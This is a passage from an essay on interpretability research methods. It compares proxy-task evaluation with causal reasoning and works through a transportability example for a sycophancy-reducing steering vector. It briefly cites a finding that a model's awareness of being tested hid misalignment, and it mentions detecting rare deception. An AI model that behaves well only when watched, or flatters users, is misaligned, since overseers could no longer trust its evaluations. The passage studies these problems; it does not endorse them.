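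The team's leading example is a bigger problem for its position. The team says that Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed misalignment, at a rate of about 8%, that the model's awareness of being tested had hidden. But the steering vectors may instead have weakened the model's restraint, and counting misbehavior under steering can't show which explanation is right. A pragmatist could answer that the proxy task was badly chosen, and that testing on a model with a known habit that appears only in tests would be better. But explaining why that test is better requires thinking about causes.

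Joshi and colleagues make the causal case. They regard causal inference as a complement to proxy tasks, one that specifies when success on a proxy should generalize. The technical name for this problem is transportability. If a steering effect depends on some feature $z$ of the prompt, the effect in a new setting is

$$\text{effect}_{\text{new}} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\,P_{\text{new}}(z).$$

Suppose a vector reduces sycophancy by 30 percentage points when users merely state an opinion, but by only 5 when they offer false evidence. If 80% of held-out prompts merely state an opinion and the rest offer false evidence, the average reduction is 25 points. If only 20% of real conversations merely state an opinion and the rest offer false evidence, the average reduction is 10. The held-out result is correct for its own mix of prompts, and more prompts from the same source would only confirm it.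 To predict the 10-point reduction, the team has to know that the kind of pressure matters and make the causal assumption that the vector's effect for each kind stays the same in the new setting.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that understanding the mechanism helps most when evidence from outside the model can't separate competing hypotheses, as with evaluation awareness. But nobody fully understands how honesty or refusal works in a large model, and a partial account can mislead, as the refusal direction did.

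A company that steers a chatbot's tone has little need for a causal account of how the steering works, because it can sample real conversations every week and switch off the steering vector if complaints rise. A team that wants to prevent rare, serious deception can't sample the cases it cares about, and an adaptive attacker will look for inputs the team didn't sample. That team needs some reason to expect its method to work beyond the cases it has tested.

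The two sides could compare their approaches by predicting a vector's effect on each of ten new datasets before anyone tests it on them. One group would use only past held-out results, and the other would also use a causal account of how the vector works. If the second group's predictions were no better, the causal account would not have helped predict the vector's effects.
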